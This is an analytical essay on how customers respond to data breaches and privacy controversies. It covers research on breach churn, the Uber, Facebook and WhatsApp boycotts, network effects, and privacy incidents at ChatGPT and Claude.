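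*The Impact of Data Breach on Short-Term Profit Margins* (Dalmadge, 2025) examined 441 breaches at 166 companies from 2013 to 2018 and found no adverse effect on profit margins. Retailers' margins fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. These findings could be consistent with a fall in share prices after a breach, because a loss of a few tenths of a percent of sales can move a share price on the day and still be too small to detect among everything else that changes a company's profit in a year.

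### Why surveys predict a larger exodus

In surveys, people describe a much harsher reaction. Javelin Strategy & Research, a consultancy, surveyed people whose information had been exposed in a breach. According to SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds*, 33 percent said they would shop elsewhere if their favourite retailer had a breach, 30 percent would change their doctor or hospital, and 25 percent would switch bank or card provider. Identity Finder sponsored the research, and its chief executive used the results to argue for better data protection.

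The number drops by about two-thirds when researchers ask people what they actually did. RAND's *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* found that only 11 percent of respondents had stopped dealing with the affected company after a breach. RAND surveyed 2,038 American adults in May and June 2015, according to JD Supra. Even 11 percent probably overstates the effect of breaches, because it relies on memory and includes people who would have left the company anyway.

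More people say they will leave a company after a breach than do, for several reasons. Survey respondents learn of the breach from the question, while many customers don't hear of one until a letter arrives. In RAND's survey, only 44 percent of people notified of a breach already knew about it. Promising to shop elsewhere is also easy, because most people already use several shops and can keep the promise by skipping one trip.

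Imagined breaches also seem to upset people more than real ones. Schlackl and colleagues found smaller effects among real Facebook victims than earlier experiments had found with invented scenarios. Participants in an experiment spend ten minutes thinking only about the scenario, whereas real victims receive a notice while dealing with other problems. This difference affects much of the literature, since nine of the 21 earlier studies they reviewed used scenarios and only three tracked the behaviour of people whose data had really been exposed. Those three are the studies of the retailer, the delivery platform and the dating site.

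People also don't always do what they plan to do after a breach. In *I Was Breached, Now What?*, kampnotoj summarises a 2023 study by Mayer and colleagues, who showed people which breaches had affected them and asked how they would respond. A follow-up survey about six months later found a substantial gap between what participants had intended and what they had done. The intended actions were mostly small tasks such as changing a password, which takes less effort than moving to another bank.

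### Who leaves, and whether the company's response helps

Frightened customers are more likely to leave than angry ones. RIT's *Better angry than afraid* describes a 2022 paper by the marketing scholar Rajendran Murthy and colleagues, which analysed consumers' written reactions to a breach. Angry customers complained but kept their habits, while frightened ones withdrew to avoid another breach. One of the researchers writes in The Conversation that the study surveyed 208 American consumers about a breach at a favourite website. A third went back without changing their password, and more than half went back after taking a precaution such as removing their card details. Fewer than one in six stayed away, which is not far from RAND's 11 percent.

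In that study, having liked the website beforehand made no meaningful difference to whether people returned. But the retailer's most frequent shoppers reacted least, and habitual digital payers on the Indian delivery platform were less likely to quit. Habit and convenience may bring people back more reliably than liking a company does. Heavy Facebook users' trust fell after they learned they were victims, while the fall among light users was smaller and not statistically significant. Heavy users may feel more let down but still be less able to leave.

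Fear grows with the apparent size of a breach, and companies can influence how large it seems. Binghamton University quotes Chatterjee, who co-wrote a paper on fear, anger and the scope of breaches, as suggesting that a company whose breach hit 500 million customers, about 16 percent of its total, might emphasise the percentage. This could persuade more customers to stay, but it would not make their data safer.

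In *Understanding Effective Data Breach Response Strategies* (2025), Li, Avik and colleagues gave 422 people short invented stories about a breach and varied the company's response. Fixing the problem, paying compensation and notifying customers all made people more willing to stay. An apology and the time since the breach had no significant effect. Respondents in RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016) had similar priorities. They valued measures to prevent a repeat, free credit monitoring and immediate notice above either an apology or compensation for financial loss.

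Companies nevertheless routinely apologise. Schlackl and colleagues list seven large breaches, at Sony, Target, Yahoo, Uber, Equifax, Marriott and Facebook. All seven companies apologised. Four offered compensation, and the other three had first concealed the breach.

The vignettes have the same weakness as the Javelin survey because they measure intention, but the comparison between responses is more trustworthy than the absolute level of anger. They also don't show whether a good response is worth its cost. If most victims come back within six months whatever the company does, compensation mainly brings them back sooner. Sabherwal concludes from the results that regulation may be needed. The Conversation article makes the same point from the company's side, arguing that a company has little incentive to do more than the minimum if customers will return regardless.

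### Whether breaches really matter so little

Together, these studies suggest that customers rarely punish a company for long after a breach. There are several reasons to think the true effect may be larger, some stronger than others.

Studies often tracked customers only briefly after a breach. Turjeman and Feinberg had three weeks of data after the announcement. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market* (2022) covered a longer period after the credit bureau Equifax announced its breach in 2017. It compared people who had already suffered identity theft with victims of an earlier breach at the health insurer Anthem, counting new credit freezes, which block lenders from seeing a person's credit file. The identity-theft victims placed fewer new freezes than the Anthem victims in the quarter of the announcement, but more from the second quarter after it until the end of the data.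 Three months of data would have suggested that the people with the most reason to worry reacted least.

Switching costs are clearly only part of the explanation at Facebook. Shoppers can easily leave a retailer, yet some of their movement was also within the company. In healthcare, where leaving is hard, some patients still left. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research by Ke, Wang and Foutz, who used location data to follow people after breaches at healthcare providers. They point out that stolen medical information can't be revoked, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card number. Most of the breaches that drew little reaction from customers involved passwords or contact details. Leaks at AI services may be closer to the medical case, because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships. But Ashley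 Madison's data was just as intimate and its users reacted only modestly, perhaps because they saw little point in leaving once the data was public.

Another possible explanation is what researchers call breach fatigue, the feeling that leaks are so common that switching companies would achieve nothing. The Facebook study tested part of this idea by comparing the 207 people who had experienced an earlier breach with the 173 who had not. Those with earlier breaches felt at least as violated and let down, but only the first-time victims became significantly less likely to say they would keep using Facebook. Fatigue may therefore weaken the urge to act more than the anger. The evidence is thin, because the estimated falls in the two groups (0.17 and 0.30 points) are too close to tell apart in a sample of this size.

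The most serious objection is that averages can hide strong reactions among the few customers who are badly harmed. Most victims of a breach never suffer fraud, so it is reasonable for them not to react. But in RAND's survey, just under 6 percent of people who had ever received a breach notice put the cost of the inconvenience at $10,000 or more. Suppose a breach exposes a million customers, 1 percent of them become victims of fraud, and 40 percent of those close their accounts. The company loses 4,000 customers, or 0.4 percent. Few studies could detect that loss among ordinary departures, even though the harmed customers reacted strongly. In the Equifax study, previous identity-theft victims closed about 7.5 percent more credit card accounts than the Anthem victims did, but that estimate is noisy.

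Even customers who react strongly to harm from a data breach may not blame the company responsible. Pang and Vance (2025), in *Breached and Denied*, traced harm from data breaches to denied mortgage applications. A rejected applicant has little reason to connect the decision with a breach at another company, perhaps years earlier, and so no reason to close an account there.

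## The boycotts of Uber, Facebook and WhatsApp

A customer whose data leaks usually finds out from a letter and decides alone what to do. In a boycott, campaigners spread the news, urge people to quit and often name a rival to use instead, which removes several obstacles to leaving. Campaigners tried this against Uber in 2017, Facebook in 2018 and WhatsApp in 2021. Only Uber clearly lost business to a competitor, probably because a rider can change apps without persuading anyone else to do the same.

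### How many riders left Uber

On Saturday, 28 January 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped serving JFK airport to support protests against President Trump's order barring citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries from the United States. Uber's drivers kept working, and the company suspended surge pricing, the automatic rise in fares when demand is high. Some people saw the cheaper rides as an attempt to break the strike, and others accused Uber of profiting from it. Critics posted screenshots of their deleted accounts under #DeleteUber. The next day, Americans downloaded the iPhone app of Lyft, Uber's main rival, more often than Uber's for the first time, according to Fortune (2017). Lyft also pledged $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union.

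Counts of the departures vary. *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest* (Shen, 2017) reports over 200,000 deleted accounts by the following Friday. GOOD quotes a later New York Times report, based on three people who knew Uber's internal figures, that about half a million people asked to delete their accounts that week. Uber (2019) told investors in its stock offering prospectus that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" stopped using its platform within days. Although most risk factors in a prospectus describe possible events, this one describes a past event that Uber could check in its own records.

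At the end of 2016 Uber had 45 million monthly users worldwide, counting anyone who took a ride or received a meal delivery during the month. The half a million deleted accounts equal about 1.1 percent of that number. The campaign was mainly American, so its effect was larger in the United States. If a quarter of Uber's users lived there, roughly the country's share of Uber's trips in late 2018, about 4 percent of American users left. This is a rough estimate, because some of the deleted accounts must have belonged to people who rarely used Uber.

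Deletions slowed sharply in the following weeks, and one of the Times's sources said Uber was still gaining users every week. It had 68 million users worldwide by the end of 2017 and 91 million a year later. That growth would hide a loss of half a million people, so evidence on whether the boycott lasted has to come from Uber's position relative to Lyft.

### How much of Uber's decline came from the boycott

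Second Measure (2017), a firm that analyses anonymised card payments, estimated Uber's share of American ride-hailing sales throughout this period. The weekly figures below come from a Recode article reposted in Low's *Uber's Market Share Has Taken a Big Hit* (2017). Other figures come from The Irish Times' *Uber still sees Lyft in the rear-view mirror*, SiliconANGLE's *Lyft market share rises as it heads toward an IPO duel* (2018) and Brasuell's *Tracking the Growth and Competition of U.S. Ride-Hailing Companies* (2019).

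| Period | Uber's share of US ride-hailing sales |
| --- | --- |
| Start of 2014 | 91% |
| Start of 2017 | 84% |
| Week before 30 January 2017 | 81% |
| Week of 30 January 2017 | 76% |
| End of May 2017 | 77% |
| August 2017 | 74% |
| September 2017 | 73% |
| October 2018 | 69% |
| May 2019 | 69% |

Uber was already losing market share before the #DeleteUber campaign. Its share fell by a little over two percentage points a year from 2014 to 2016, and at about the same pace from September 2017 to May 2019. In the months between those periods, it fell by 11 points. The earlier trend accounts for fewer than two of those points, so something else in 2017 caused the other nine or so.

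The boycott is the obvious explanation for about half of the nine-point drop in Uber's share. Uber lost five points in the week of 30 January, and Lyft gained about as much. Lyft was also expanding that year, but it is very unlikely to have entered enough new areas in one week to cause a change that large. The previous week's figure may include the first weekend of the protest, in which case five points is slightly too low. Weekly figures also vary more than monthly ones. By the end of May, Uber had recovered only one point.

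Yet Second Measure reported that Uber's American sales fell steeply in January and February but were back to their previous level by March. A company can recover its sales without recovering its share if the market is growing. Suppose Uber sold $81 million of rides a week in a $100 million market before the boycott. If it later sells $81 million again but has a 77 percent share, the market has grown to about $105 million, and all the growth has gone to rivals, whose sales have risen from $19 million to $24 million. An analyst who looked only at Uber's sales would conclude that the boycott had ended by March.

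Riders seem to have replaced Uber with Lyft. In December 2016, about 13 percent of American ride-hailing customers used only Lyft. That share had risen to nearly 17 percent by the following March and 19 percent by September, while the share who used both services stayed at around 10 percent. If the protest had mainly led Uber's customers to try Lyft as well, the group using both would have grown. Some of the increase may instead have come from new customers who chose Lyft first, and the percentages don't distinguish them from people who left Uber.

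The rest of the 2017 decline is harder to attribute because so much else went wrong for Uber that year. On 19 February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published a blog post alleging sexual harassment at the company. The hashtag returned, and more than 3,500 Twitter users posted it within about two days (Marinova, 2017). Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued Uber over trade secrets. Journalists revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to show city officials a fake version of its app without real cars. The chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned in June, and Uber later disclosed a data breach. In its prospectus, Uber blames "adverse publicity events" for the damage to its position in the United States and Canada that year, but doesn't estimate how much each event contributed. Uber's new managers, who were about to sell shares, may also have preferred to blame their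 predecessors' scandals rather than Uber's prices or service.

Lyft's expansion is the main alternative explanation. By August 2017 it offered rides statewide in 40 states, up from eight, and its prices and treatment of drivers may also have attracted people. Uber's lead in downloads had already been shrinking for years. Data from the firm App Annie, reported in The Drive's *Lyft Is Catching Up to Uber in Total App Downloads* (2017), put that lead at 255 percent in 2015, 165 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in the first five months of 2017. The ratio of Uber's downloads to Lyft's fell by a quarter in 2016 and by about a third after that, so the scandals may have sped up a shift already under way.

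Lyft's revenue per active rider suggests that the boycott helped the company. BloombergQuint's *Lyft Wants Investors to Know It's the 'Better Boyfriend'* reports that this figure rose 36 percent in the first half of 2017, to $25. Lyft told investors that riders were using it "instead of competing offerings" because they liked its brand and values. Expansion into new places doesn't obviously explain the rise, since it brings in more riders but doesn't necessarily make each one spend more. But Lyft's revenue is only its cut of the fare, so it also rises when the company takes a larger cut or pays drivers smaller bonuses.

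Lyft's expansion was a confounder, but it also let more angry Uber customers switch, since those in towns without Lyft could not. A boycott and a rival's growth can therefore amplify each other, and adding up their separate effects would miss this. A good test would compare cities where Lyft was already well established in January 2017 with cities it reached later. In the first group, customers could switch immediately, and expansion would explain little of any shift to Lyft.

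Other sources agree that Lyft gained but disagree about how much. The card-data firm TXN Solutions, quoted by KQED, estimated that Lyft's American share rose from about 17 to 26 percent during 2017. FreightWaves' *Lyft the first unicorn to file an IPO in 2019* (2019) notes that Lyft claimed 39 percent in its own filing, while Second Measure put Lyft's share at 28.9 percent. Second Measure's figures slightly overstate Uber's share, because Uber Eats orders looked the same as rides on a card statement.

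By 2018 the boycott had little to do with the competition between Uber and Lyft. Lyft took six years to reach 500 million rides and less than one more to reach a billion. *Ride-Sharing Service Lyft Has Delivered Its 1 Billionth Ride* (Price, 2018) attributes this partly to 20 new markets. Uber wrote that its share fell in most regions that year partly because rivals offered heavy discounts, which it felt it had to match. The campaign itself probably reduced Uber's share of the American market by four or five percentage points, and later figures show no sign that Uber won them back.

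### What Facebook's users did after Cambridge Analytica

The Facebook scandal involved far more people and a clearer misuse of data. It began with a quiz app that Aleksandr Kogan, a data scientist, developed in 2013. According to Wikipedia's *Facebook–Cambridge Analytica data scandal*, the app also collected data on quiz-takers' friends through Open Graph, Facebook's platform for outside developers, and Cambridge Analytica used the data to help the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. When the story broke in March 2018, campaigners urged people to delete Facebook.

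Many Facebook users seem to have pulled back from the platform, according to a Pew Research Center survey of American adults conducted from 29 May to 11 June 2018. In the previous 12 months, 54 percent of Facebook users had adjusted their privacy settings, 42 percent had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26 percent had deleted the app from their phone. About three-quarters had done at least one of these. Among users aged 18 to 29, 44 percent had deleted the app.

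These figures are weak evidence of the scandal's effect, because more than nine of the 12 months came before it and Pew didn't ask why people had taken a break. Without the same question from an earlier year, it is unclear whether 42 percent was unusual. People who deleted the app could also have reinstalled it a week later. On the other hand, all 3,413 people in the sample (a number given by Sun Journal) still used Facebook, so the survey missed anyone who had closed their account for good. MarTech's *Survey* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll at the end of April in which 74 percent of Facebook users still visited every day.

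Measures of usage point in different directions, depending on what they count:

| Measure | Period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the US using Facebook on mobile devices | April 2018, against April 2017 | +7%, to 188.6 million |
| Estimated daily minutes per American adult user | 2018, against 2017 | +1.8%, to 42 minutes |
| Likes, shares and posts | Since April 2018, as of June 2019 | Almost −20% |

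The first figure appears in Capacity Interactive's *Facebook Usage Increased After Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018), which took it from Business Insider. It can't show that usage increased after the scandal, because a comparison with the previous April includes 11 months of growth before the scandal broke. The second is an estimate from eMarketer's *Changes to Facebook Advertising After Cambridge Analytica* (2018). eMarketer had lowered it after a run of bad news about Facebook, and the increase was smaller than the 3.6 and 6.0 percent of the two years before. Its analysts thought that few people had deleted their profiles.

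The third, which the analytics firm Mixpanel gave to The Guardian, is the best evidence that people used Facebook less. *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (Hern, 2019) reports that these actions fell by more than 10 percent within a month of April 2018. They recovered somewhat over the summer and fell again in the autumn and winter, apart from a short rally around the American midterm elections. The initial drop and partial recovery resemble what happened after the data breaches, but the second decline doesn't. It coincided with further data controversies, so it could be a response to those or part of a gradual loss of interest in Facebook. Mixpanel's baseline was April, when people were already arguing about the scandal, which may have raised or lowered the starting point. Facebook replied that usage by other measures was still growing.

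Two other changes happened at almost the same time. In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts from friends above posts from publishers and businesses in its news feed. Fortune (2018) suggests that this change, as well as the scandal, may explain the falling engagement. The change could easily have cut the time people spent watching videos and reading articles, but it explains a fall in likes and shares less well, since Facebook meant it to encourage interaction. On 25 May, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and Facebook had to ask European users to review how it used their data. That request may have led some people to leave even if they had never heard of Cambridge Analytica.

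Comparing Facebook's reported daily users in Europe with those in the United States and Canada gives a rough estimate of the European law's effect. In the United States and Canada, the number was 185 million in each of the first three quarters of 2018. In Europe, it fell from 282 million to 279 million and then 278 million, before returning to 282 million in the fourth quarter. Both regions had the scandal and the new feed, but only Europe had the new law, so the law is the likelier cause of most of the temporary loss of 4 million. Europeans may also have cared more about the scandal, which this comparison can't rule out.

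A partial withdrawal, in which people stayed on Facebook but did less there, could explain why the number of daily users stayed flat while likes fell. Some of their attention probably moved to Instagram, which the same company owns. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, said the scandal had no meaningful effect on the business.

### The rush from WhatsApp to Signal

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014, began telling its users that they had to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or stop using the app. Close to 2 billion people faced this choice, according to *Online Platform Privacy Policies* (2022), a study of how South African users reacted. Many users concluded that Facebook would be able to read their messages.

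They were wrong, because WhatsApp's messages stayed end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the sender and recipient can read them. The update concerned messages between users and businesses, and how WhatsApp would share information about them with Facebook. The digital-rights group EFF points out that the more important change came in 2016, when WhatsApp first gave Facebook access to phone numbers and to data on how often people used the app. Be Connected's *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021), on an Australian government website, says the 2016 change went mostly unnoticed.

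The misunderstanding made the reaction bigger, but users had some reason to be suspicious. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had opposed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, argued that the episode confirmed its earlier warnings. The main difference from 2016 was that a pop-up with a deadline interrupted nearly every user. Like a replaced bank card, it made people think about a service they normally used without thinking.

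Signal and Telegram, two rival messaging apps, gained users immediately. Elon Musk and Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents on American surveillance, both recommended Signal, which is run by a non-profit foundation. The data firm Appfigures estimated that more than 5 million people downloaded Signal in one weekend, Gizmodo Australia reported. Some of the downloads probably had a different cause, since the big American networks suspended Donald Trump in the same days, after the Capitol riot, and many of his supporters were looking for other apps.

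WhatsApp gave way on the timing, moving the deadline to 15 May and spending the extra months explaining the changes, as explain.co.za's *Is WhatsApp REALLY changing?* describes. The delay may also have helped it keep users. A common deadline gives friends a reason to switch apps together, and once it had passed without anyone losing access, they could put off the decision.

Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose of Aarhus University in Denmark studied how WhatsApp's users responded to the update. The university's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* reports that about 26 percent of the users in the study wanted to switch to other apps because of it, and a quarter of those succeeded. Only 0.5 percent of all users uninstalled WhatsApp.

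In a group of 1,000 such users, 260 would want to switch and about 65 would manage it, but only 5 would delete WhatsApp. Switching successfully can't have meant leaving WhatsApp altogether, since most people who moved to another app kept WhatsApp too. The download figures were therefore an accurate count of people who added Signal but a badly misleading measure of how many left WhatsApp. The study relied on self-reports, and its participants may not represent WhatsApp users in every country. Still, even if the true uninstall rate were several times higher, it would be far below the 26 percent who wanted to switch.

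WhatsApp kept growing. In 2025, researchers from the University of Vienna and SBA Research, an Austrian security institute, used a since-fixed flaw in how the app finds a user's contacts to count 3.5 billion accounts worldwide. That number isn't directly comparable with the 2 billion users of 2021, because one person may have several accounts and some accounts are inactive. WhatsApp may still have had a small loss in 2021 that later growth covered, but the count makes a lasting exodus very unlikely.

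### Why people can leave Uber alone but not WhatsApp

A product has a *network effect* when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Someone who moves from WhatsApp to Signal can message only those contacts who also use Signal. The Aarhus researchers attributed the failed attempts to leave mainly to strong network effects, along with missing features in the other apps and the feeling of losing control over which contacts were on which app.

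Suppose Anna has *n* contacts on WhatsApp, each worth *v* dollars a month to her, and the data sharing bothers her as much as a charge of *p* dollars a month would. If *k* of her contacts also use Signal, and the two apps are otherwise equally good, she gains by leaving WhatsApp only if

*v* × *k* > *v* × *n* − *p*, or *k* > *n* − *p*/*v*

If a WhatsApp user has 50 contacts worth 20 cents a month each and puts the privacy cost at $2, the app is worth $8 a month to her. She would leave only if more than 40 of those contacts were on Signal. If only five have moved, Signal is worth $1 to her, and she stays. If all 50 moved together, Signal would be worth $10 to her, and everyone would be better off if the others feel as she does. But each of them waits for the others, so a large majority can dislike a company's conduct and still stay.

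Group conversations are even harder to move. If each person had a 26 percent chance of switching, independently of the rest, the chance that all six members of a family group would switch would be 0.26⁶, or about 0.03 percent. Family members influence one another, so the true figure is higher, but one member who won't switch is enough to keep the group on WhatsApp. Anna can add Signal with almost no effort and use it with whoever else has it. Multihoming, or using both apps, is therefore the natural response, and it leaves WhatsApp's user count unchanged.

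Facebook users also have friends on the network who make it hard to leave, plus years of photos, event invitations and groups. In the experiment by Schlackl and colleagues, people who imagined that most of their friends were on only one network were more willing to stay on it after a breach. People who want to leave can instead post and read less without telling anyone, which fits the fall in likes and shares better than a mass departure would.

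Uber also has a network effect, because more riders attract more drivers, which shortens waits. But a rider needs only a driver nearby, not any particular person on the app. Lyft already had drivers in many cities, so a rider who objected to Uber could switch the next day and lose almost nothing. Uber acknowledges in its prospectus that switching costs are low and that consumers tend to move to the cheapest or best provider.

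The lost business therefore didn't depend on how serious the offence was. Uber lost customers after charging normal fares for a few hours during a strike. Facebook had allowed the collection of data on up to 87 million people, and its daily users in North America didn't fall. Politics may explain some of the difference, since Uber's critics acted at the height of the protests against the travel ban and Lyft presented itself as the decent alternative. But the difference probably isn't just that Uber's users were angrier, because in the WhatsApp study a quarter of users wanted to leave and hardly any did.

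### Where an AI chatbot fits

A chatbot user is in much the same position as an Uber rider. The user's conversations are mostly with the software, so moving from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini doesn't mean losing contact with friends. Card records from Egan and colleagues suggest that many people regard the leading services as close substitutes. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is thus closer to #DeleteUber than to the campaigns against Facebook and WhatsApp. Shared workspaces and other group features bring back some of the network effect, mainly for workplaces and families that pay for a joint plan.

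Uber, however, charges for each trip, so a rider who has lost trust in the company stops paying by not booking another, while a chatbot subscriber keeps paying until they cancel. Free chatbot users, like Uber's riders, can leave without closing their accounts. A chatbot boycott may therefore show up in usage sooner than in subscription revenue.

Saved history can also keep a subscriber from leaving, because a rival can't match it on the first day. In the earlier example, a subscriber who valued ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $28 switched after an incident reduced ChatGPT's value by $3. If ChatGPT's memory of this person is worth another $4, its value after the incident is $31, and the person stays.

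Conversation history, however, belongs to one person, while a WhatsApp user's contacts have to decide for themselves whether to move. If the old service lets users export their conversations and the new one can read them, a user can move most of that history without waiting for anyone else. Even without an export, a user can leave the old conversations where they are and ask new questions elsewhere. People who added Signal did much the same, but they needed their contacts to join, whereas a new AI service is useful from the first day.

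A chatbot's memory of its users may also affect how long a boycott lasts. An Uber rider who tried Lyft for a month could go back without losing anything, and Uber's sales recovered by March. Someone who uses a rival chatbot for six months builds up a new history there, which they would have to abandon or move to go back. Memory should therefore reduce the number of people who leave after an incident, but make those who leave less likely to return.

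## Privacy controversies at ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek

A chatbot user who dislikes how a company handles private conversations can switch to a rival about as easily as an Uber rider could, but there is little evidence that many have. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek hold the cancellation records that could settle the question. The public figures mostly show growth, and a company can grow while losing some users. Research suggests that some users keep using the chatbot but share less with it.

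### The bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the bug was in software that fetches stored user data. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and could go to the next person whose request used it. A change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

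The same fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Other subscribers could have seen their names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their cards. OpenAI apologised, contacted the affected subscribers and said it believed very few people's details had reached anyone else.

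OpenAI's account contains no figures on cancellations or use. The company was well placed to measure the reaction, because it had identified the exposed subscribers and largely chance determined who they were. The other subscribers active that morning had the same product and saw the same news, so they would make a good comparison group. Even so, only a fairly large effect would have been detectable. If 100,000 subscribers were active in the window, the bug exposed 1,200 of them. At churn of 6.4 percent a month, the average for OpenAI estimated from card records, about 77 of those 1,200 would have cancelled within a month anyway, give or take about 17 from random variation. Churn among the exposed subscribers would have had to reach nearly 8 percent before an analyst could be confident that the bug had driven anyone away.

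### Italy's ban and the people who got round it

Eleven days after the bug, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Italy's ban took ChatGPT away from everyone, including people who had no objection to it, so a fall in Italian usage that April would not show distrust. The ban does let researchers see how hard people tried to keep using it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracks Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and the use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It uses data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in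 Italy without the ban.

On the first working day of Italy's ban, the measure of VPN searches was 52.2 percentage points above the estimate, and it averaged 20.6 points above over the working week. Google scales these figures between 0 and 1 within each country and period, so they do not show what share of Italy's searches were about VPNs. Use of Tor bridges, entry points that are hard for firewalls to recognise, was just under 10 percent above the estimate that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

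Neither figure measures how many people regained access to ChatGPT. VPN searches fell over the next three days, which could mean that people had found a VPN or that they had given up. The two economists had no daily data on VPN use, and in their 2024 revision they call the evidence of circumvention tentative. They also note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's best-known result, a fall of about 50 percent in Italian programmers' output in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, did not hold up when they revised their paper. The original figure measured how often about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released finished software. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used broader measures of output for over 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect,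 although Italian users resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's errors may have been slowing them down.

So some Italians wanted ChatGPT enough to look for a way around a privacy ruling, but the data can't show how many, or how many others were content to do without it. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users that November, but that worldwide total can't show whether Italians came back.

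### What Reddit users said about these events

People's reactions to the bug and the ban are easier to follow in their posts than in their behavior. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts written between December 2022 and July 2024 on r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum on chatbots. They trained a program on 1,200 hand-labelled posts, and it classed 30,240 posts, or 1.2 percent, as about security or privacy.

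The study then examined 38 events using interrupted time series analysis. For each event, it fitted a trend to the daily number of posts on a topic over the seven weeks before, and tested whether the number jumped or its trend changed in the seven weeks after. Posts about personal data and platform security increased after the March 2023 bug, and posts about European privacy law increased after Italy's ban. Users wrote more about trade secrets after Samsung employees reportedly pasted confidential company data into ChatGPT that April.

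These events came so close together that the method can't fully separate their effects. The seven weeks after the bug include the Italian ban and the Samsung leak, and the seven weeks before it include OpenAI's decision to let outside developers build on its models, which Ali and colleagues also link to a rise in privacy posts. The study had no comparison forum either. The subject of a post helps show which event prompted it, since a complaint about European law probably has more to do with Italy than with Samsung. The researchers also read posts around each event to check the results.

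More posts about privacy do not necessarily mean that fewer people are using a chatbot. One person who had seen strangers' conversations in their chat history planned to delete their account once a refund arrived, but it is not known whether they did. Some users blamed the regulator instead of OpenAI, calling Europe's privacy rules excessive. Others had given up on digital privacy altogether and saw no reason to single out a chatbot.

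### Shared chats, preserved chats and the training default

In the summer of 2025, people found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created public links to these chats, and an option allowed search engines to list them. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) note in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* that something similar happened to Google's Bard, now Gemini, in 2023.

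The best evidence of a reaction is one woman's account. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users recruited between August and October 2025. One participant had learned a week or two earlier that people's chats were on Google. She cut back sharply on ChatGPT, stopped signing in and asked it only general questions. She also wondered whether the same would happen with Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI in her bank's app. If many people reacted like her, comparing ChatGPT with its rivals would understate the damage, because the incident would have hurt the rivals too. OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's main model that August, so a dip in use would have had more than one possible cause.

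In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI, as part of its copyright dispute with The New York Times, to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. Even users who cared a great deal about privacy might have stayed, because closing an account would not have removed chats already covered by the order. They could also blame the court or the newspaper, since OpenAI fought the order in public. Users were more likely to say less in future chats, which would not appear in cancellation figures.

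The longest-running controversy, over training on ChatGPT conversations, has no single date around which to measure user departures. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and on business customers' data only if they opt in. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a blog post based largely on OpenAI's help page, notes that opting out doesn't affect data already used. Rating a reply with a thumbs up or down also lets OpenAI use the whole conversation. In September 2026, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reported switching training off and later finding it on again. Several others, some in the European Union, said their setting had never changed. OpenAI said it respects users' choices but didn't explain the reports.

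With this default in place, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any other mobile app, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which summarizes estimates from the market-data firm Sensor Tower. The default hasn't stopped most people from using ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that they accept it, since anyone who has never opened the settings page may not know that it exists.

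### Claude's change of policy

Anthropic used to keep ordinary consumer chats out of its training data. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out, and would store chats for up to five years instead of 30 days if users allowed training. Existing users had to choose by a deadline in the autumn, on a screen where the training setting was already on.

The screen resembled WhatsApp's pop-up of January 2021, except that Claude's users could refuse and carry on as before. Opting out was much easier than leaving, so even strong opposition could have produced few departures. The share of users who opted out would be a better measure of how many people minded, though it would still be too low, because some people click through such screens without reading them.

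Claude's audience figures don't show whether the policy change drove users away. Huang reports that the number of people using Claude on apps and the web rose 452 percent in the year to May 2026, a period that includes the change. If the new policy had permanently driven away ten of every 100 original users, growth without it would have been 462 percent, a difference too small to notice in the total. Much of the growth also came after the Pentagon dispute of early 2026, which had nothing to do with training data.

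The card records that Egan and colleagues used cover the autumn of 2025, so an analyst could compare renewals at Anthropic with those at OpenAI, whose training default did not change. However, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits on its paid plans at about the same time, which gave heavy users a reason to cancel that was unrelated to privacy.

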